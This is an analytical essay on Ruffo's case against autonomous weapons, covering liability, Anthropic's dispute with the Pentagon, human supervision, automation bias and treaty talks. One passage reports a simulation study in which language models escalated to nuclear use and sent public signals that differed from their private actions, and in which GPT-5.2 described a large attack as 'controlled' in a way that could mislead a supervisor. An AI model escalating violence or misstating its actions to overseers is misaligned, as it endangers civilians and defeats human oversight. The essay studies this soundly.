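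State responsibility covers the farmers' case fairly well. A state answers for violations by its armed forces whatever weapon they used, so nobody has to find a guilty individual first. Command responsibility fits less well because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and as Ruffo says, a machine commits no fault. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Prosecutors would have to charge the colonel over his own decision to use the drone, and they would have difficulty proving a criminal state of mind if he had trusted the certificate.

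Danet's confidence also dates from 2015, when he described the robots in use as remotely controlled and expected them to remain so for a good while. He accepted that machines with autonomy in the human sense would require a thorough reform of law and ethics, but doubted that killer robots would have such autonomy. The volume is therefore most reassuring about remotely controlled machines, where a human still fires.

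Even if humans always remain responsible, autonomous weapons take away a decision about particular people by someone who could have looked again and refused. The engineer, the minister and the colonel each decided about the drone in general. After the strike, none of them can explain why they took the farmers for fighters, because none of them made that judgment. No liability rule can restore the missing decision. Ruffo also cannot base her prohibition on responsibility alone, because by her own account people would still answer for the deaths. As in her argument about moral agency, she needs the premise that someone able to refuse must be present.

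### Programmers as targets and mercenaries

Once soldiers no longer make the final decision, the people who design the weapon matter more. Ruffo writes that the moral decision now comes earlier, and that, apart from the state's authority, the designer's conscience may be the only one left that could stop an autonomous weapon before its launch.

Ruffo argues that under the law of war, a company that sells technology to the armed forces, even cloud storage, could become a lawful military target, just as an arms factory can. She asks whether people who write code or look after a server know this, as people who assemble bombs may. At the very least, she argues, their employer should make sure that they fully consent. On the usual reading of the law, an enemy may attack the factory or the data centre, but the workers remain civilians whose deaths count in the assessment of proportionality. Ruffo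 blurs this distinction when she speaks of the employees themselves as targets. Her demand for consent is still reasonable, since workers inside the building may die even if they are not lawful targets themselves.

Ruffo also asks whether programmers who knowingly build weapons that soldiers cannot effectively supervise resemble mercenaries, who have no right to the protections of prisoners of war. Like mercenaries, these programmers work for money, contribute to combat and may have no official tie to the warring parties. She leaves the question open. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, however, mercenaries must take a direct part in the fighting and must not be nationals of a party to the conflict, so an American who writes code for the Pentagon in California is not one. The comparison works better as a political warning that a state gives away part of its monopoly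 on legitimate force when it lets a company's product both choose targets and fire.

Ruffo's example of people acting on conscience is the protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up the analysis of drone footage by automatically classifying images of objects and people. According to KQED's *Google Employees Quit in Protest Over Military Artificial Intelligence Program*, more than 3,000 employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and about a dozen resigned. Ruffo writes that those who left did not want to help build technology intended to harm human beings. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) gives a wider range of motives, including Google's political decisions and the loss of users' trust. Maven classified images but did not fire weapons, so those who objected to its use in drone warfare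 held themselves responsible for a very early step towards a possible death.

Resigning keeps an engineer's conscience clear but does not necessarily stop the work, because the company can hire someone else. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies covered by agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, left that October over its current military contracts.

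### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until the 27th to agree, and said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

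Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The dispute was about what the military might do in future. In April, the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any comparable model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

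The courts have since disagreed. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and misused the statute on supply chain risks. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. The California ruling remained in effect.

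Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Both lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither will settle whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

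Commenting on the dispute in March, Ruffo found it "terrifying" that a private company had to remind one of the world's oldest democracies of human rights and the limits of war. She was somewhat reassured that a start-up had set ethical limits instead of considering only its profits. But because a company can change its ethical direction at any time, she wants citizens to debate such choices, especially at elections.

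Anthropic's reasons support Ruffo's caution. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, rejects mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, but he objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI is not reliable enough and proper guardrails do not exist yet. He writes that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he offered to help the department make the systems more reliable. Ruffo would still object to the weapons if that work succeeded, but Amodei might not.

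The California court found that Anthropic's refusal was a purely contractual restriction, and that the company had no technical means to enforce it and could not directly see how the military used Claude. According to Ruffo, responsibility for a strike begins with the company that designed the program. Anthropic could therefore have to answer for an attack that its contract prohibited and that it had no way of detecting.

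## What must human supervision include, and would a ban secure it?

Ruffo's case against autonomous firing depends on a person who can refuse. That person also needs time, evidence and training, because an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen provides no real check. When Legros interviewed her in 2026, Ruffo called for "effective human supervision", a term she attributes to non-governmental organisations. Much of the detail comes from her earlier article, *Avons-nous le choix d'utiliser l'IA en temps de guerre*.

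### The checks before a strike

Suppose software proposes that an air force bomb a warehouse because it contains weapons. Under Ruffo's standard, people must first check how old the images are, where the phone records came from and whether anyone could have tampered with them. Ruffo also asks whether an army may use such records at all, since the law protects civilians' property in war and might also protect their private data. She leaves that question open.

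Someone then certifies the target by confirming from the evidence that the building is a military object. Even a military building may be next to a clinic, so people also have to judge how much force is acceptable and whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Once the system is running, an operator must be able to step in quickly if it malfunctions.

Human supervision works only if the supervisors understand the algorithm well enough to spot its errors and gaps, and are willing to doubt it. Ruffo writes that this ability is not natural and that soldiers and officers have to learn it through both technical and ethical training. Software may suggest a result to them but must never impose one.

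Ruffo de Calabre told Legros that a final veto is not enough, because by then the targeting is already far advanced. The officer who holds the veto sees a marked building and a recommendation. If the building was a weapons warehouse until a year ago and is now a school, the roof looks the same, and nothing on the screen gives the officer a reason to refuse. Colleagues have also already prepared the aircraft and the bomb, so the officer would have to justify refusing but not approving.

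### Petrov's doubt

Ruffo's model supervisor is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a secret bunker near Moscow when the early-warning system, Oko, reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Petrov decided the alarm was false. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for the heat of missiles taking off.

Petrov described "a funny feeling" in his stomach, and the small number of missiles made him suspicious. Ruffo is more interested in why he was able to doubt. Petrov had studied engineering at a military radio-technical school in Kiev, whereas his colleagues, he said, were professional soldiers who had learned to obey. They might not have suspected a technical fault. Ruffo concludes that supervisors need to know how their machines fail.

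The Petrov story is weaker evidence than she suggests. She writes that Petrov refrained from starting the Third World War, but his job was to report an attack, and his superiors would have decided how to respond. Petrov was guessing when he said his colleagues would have acted differently. If the missiles had been real, the same doubt would have been a disaster. An army therefore needs people who can tell a good warning from a bad one, which is harder than distrusting warnings in general.

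Petrov also doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, an expectation that came from neither Oko nor his engineering degree. Someone checking the warehouse could similarly use a recent report from a person who had been there. Technical training helps supervisors question the software, but they often need independent information to find out whether it is wrong.

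### Software that advises on war

Ruffo thinks letting a program decide when to start a war is a very bad use of AI. She argues that an algorithm trained on Graham Allison's sixteen cases of rising powers would "inevitably" choose war because, by her count, thirteen of them ended in war. Allison himself counts twelve in his 2017 book *Destined for War*. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and Germany's rise in Europe since 1990.

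The difference between 75% and 81% hardly matters, but "inevitably" does not follow from either figure. A program given only the frequency of war and asked for the likelier outcome would predict war every time, but predicting a war is different from choosing one. If its designers instructed it to avoid war, it might search for what the four peaceful cases had in common. Ruffo notes that Allison never planned to build such a program. Her better argument comes from the just war tradition. It allows war only as a last resort and only when a competent authority decides on it, and a program is not such an authority, however accurate its forecasts are.

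She also wrote in 2020 that the United States seemed to be seriously considering an autonomous AI for nuclear launches. In the headline of the article she cites, the proposal comes from American experts, not the government. The experts worried that faster missiles leave a president less time to respond.

By 2026 she could cite *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models, drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, met six times, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty actions that ranged from complete surrender to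 all-out nuclear war and were described to them in words, without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and told only the side that had made the move.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Each model played fourteen sides, including both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
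|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and the accident rule produced both of GPT-5.2's cases, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing.

Ruffo cites Payne's experiment to contrast AI systems with humans, but it had no human players. Payne compared the models with leaders in the historical record, who faced real deaths rather than points in a game. He also assigned the models roles, and one of the two leaders was a risk-taker. An earlier experiment that Payne cites supports the contrast more directly. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis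 between the United States and China.

Payne's results on deadlines matter more for supervision. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a time limit and in every game with a deadline. An officer who had tested it only without a deadline would have considered it cautious. Its explanations could also have misled a supervisor. In one game it described a large nuclear attack as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", just before an accident turned the attack into all-out war. Newer models have since replaced all three models he tested, so the percentages may no longer apply, but it is still good advice to test a system under the conditions in which people will use it.

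### Too many targets, too little time

The most practical objection to Ruffo's standard is that modern war is too fast for it. If software proposes a hundred targets a day and a proper check takes two hours, an army needs 200 hours of work a day, or 25 analysts working eight-hour shifts. At twenty seconds per target, one person could approve all hundred in about half an hour.

The second figure is realistic. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 and Local Call that he spent about twenty seconds on each target that a program called Lavender proposed, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the outlets' sources, the main check was whether the target was a man. The Israeli army replied that its analysts must examine each target independently. If the officer's account is accurate, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a human approved every strike, but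 the supervision was close to worthless.

Besides lacking time, people may trust a machine too much. Ruffo suggests that they feel inferior to its powers of calculation. Her example is the Skynet case, in which the person who reported on the program presented the mislabelling of a journalist as a success. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with or without advice from an AI system or a human. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. This supports Ruffo's demand for technical training but also suggests that a short course could make supervisors worse. However, the participants were members of the public, and soldiers under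 fire might behave differently.

Ruffo's own example from 2026, the strike on a school in Minab, is harder to assess because she offers no evidence that a program selected the building. The strike is established, but AI's part in it is still an allegation. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) mentions reports that link American military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians, which is a broader claim.

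How supervision could have helped depends on how the building was chosen, which is not known. If a database still listed it as military, someone checking the age of the data might have caught the mistake, while an officer with a final veto probably would not have. If software misread an image, a second source of information would have been more useful. If people chose the building without any AI, the case is not evidence about supervising machines, though most of the same checks would still have been necessary.

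Ruffo replies to the objection about speed that restraint is an investment in a lasting peace, though she admits that soldiers in the middle of a fight may not see its use. She also argues that human judgment has military value. Because machines will learn from an enemy's predictable movements, she expects imagination and the ability to surprise to become more useful.

This is convincing for a planned attack on a building, which will usually still be there in two hours. An army that can't check a hundred targets can attack fewer. It is much less convincing when a missile is seconds away from a ship, but Ruffo's limit concerns human targets, and the missile is an object. The difficult cases are in between, such as fighters who are about to fire a mortar and then drive off. Ruffo does not discuss the fact that her standard would sometimes let them escape, and that some of them would kill people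 later.

### A moral limit or a treaty?

Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance that includes Human Rights Watch and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, urged governments in August 2026 to open negotiations on a legal instrument. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed to target people, bans those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and regulates the rest. Ruffo wrote in 2020 that these organisations were calling for a preventive moratorium, but this understates their demand, since Human Rights Watch had already called for a pre-emptive ban by treaty in 2012.

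She agrees with them that a human must decide to fire at a person. But she calls this a moral red line, and neither the 2020 article nor the 2026 interview endorses a treaty. Her reasoning does point towards one. She writes that law can punish, while ethics can only defend, and that armies tend to forget legal limits once they hold a tempting tool. She compares such a tool to Plato's ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible and so lets him do wrong without fear. Her example is American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, countries with which the United States was not at war. The strikes are a reason to set limits early, but they also show that legal limits can fail, since they raised problems under existing law.

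A ban on autonomous firing would not by itself secure the supervision Ruffo de Calabre wants, because a state could comply by having one officer approve hundreds of targets a day. To prevent this, a treaty would have to impose duties such as checking the data and training the supervisors. It would also have to cover software that only recommends targets, such as Lavender.

Didier Danet, a researcher at Saint-Cyr, objects that autonomy is too vague a concept to ban. He has a point, since Ruffo herself wavers between two definitions. But a rule can be useful even if its limits are vague. The law of war already forbids "excessive" harm to civilians, which is at least as hard to define. A treaty could also describe the forbidden act without using the word "autonomy".

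The legal scholar Éric Pomès argues that existing rules are enough. Armies must already respect discrimination and proportionality, and Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Ruffo cites, requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. These rules exclude a weapon that can't tell farmers from fighters. However, each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them, and the United States has not ratified the protocol. More importantly for Ruffo, an accurate weapon could pass the review without any human choosing its targets, so Pomès's argument answers her worry about errors but not her moral limit.

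France has tried to settle the matter by distinguishing fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it rejects, from partly autonomous ones. The first category is narrow. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee described it as covering systems that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without any assessment by the military command. If a commander sent a drone to attack any armed fighter it found in one valley over the next hour, France could class the drone as partly autonomous because it would stay within its framework. Ruffo would forbid it because no human would have chosen the people it killed.

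### Where the treaty talks stand

On 5 September 2026, 128 states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. This weakens Danet's objection, although campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to dilute the text.

The harder question, whether to negotiate a treaty, came before the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva that November. Belgium, Ruffo's country, was one of seven states that proposed negotiations. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November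 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step, because states now have a mandate to start drafting an instrument. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the ministry's statement beside a news report that names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The two judgments are compatible, since diplomats can draft a text for two years without settling whether it will be binding. In KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its demand that humans keep control over the use of force.

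Support is wider at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, though its resolutions on weapons do not bind states. A resolution on autonomous weapons won the support of 156 states in 2025. The figure for 2026 was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva group to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

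According to the White House, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding does not cover conventional weapons, so most of the strikes that concern Ruffo fall outside it.

States that want a binding treaty could also negotiate one outside the Geneva convention, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and they would probably stay out of a weapons treaty like this too. Other states would still have a reason to sign, given Ruffo's principle that states should build only weapons that comply with the rules they would want their enemies to follow.
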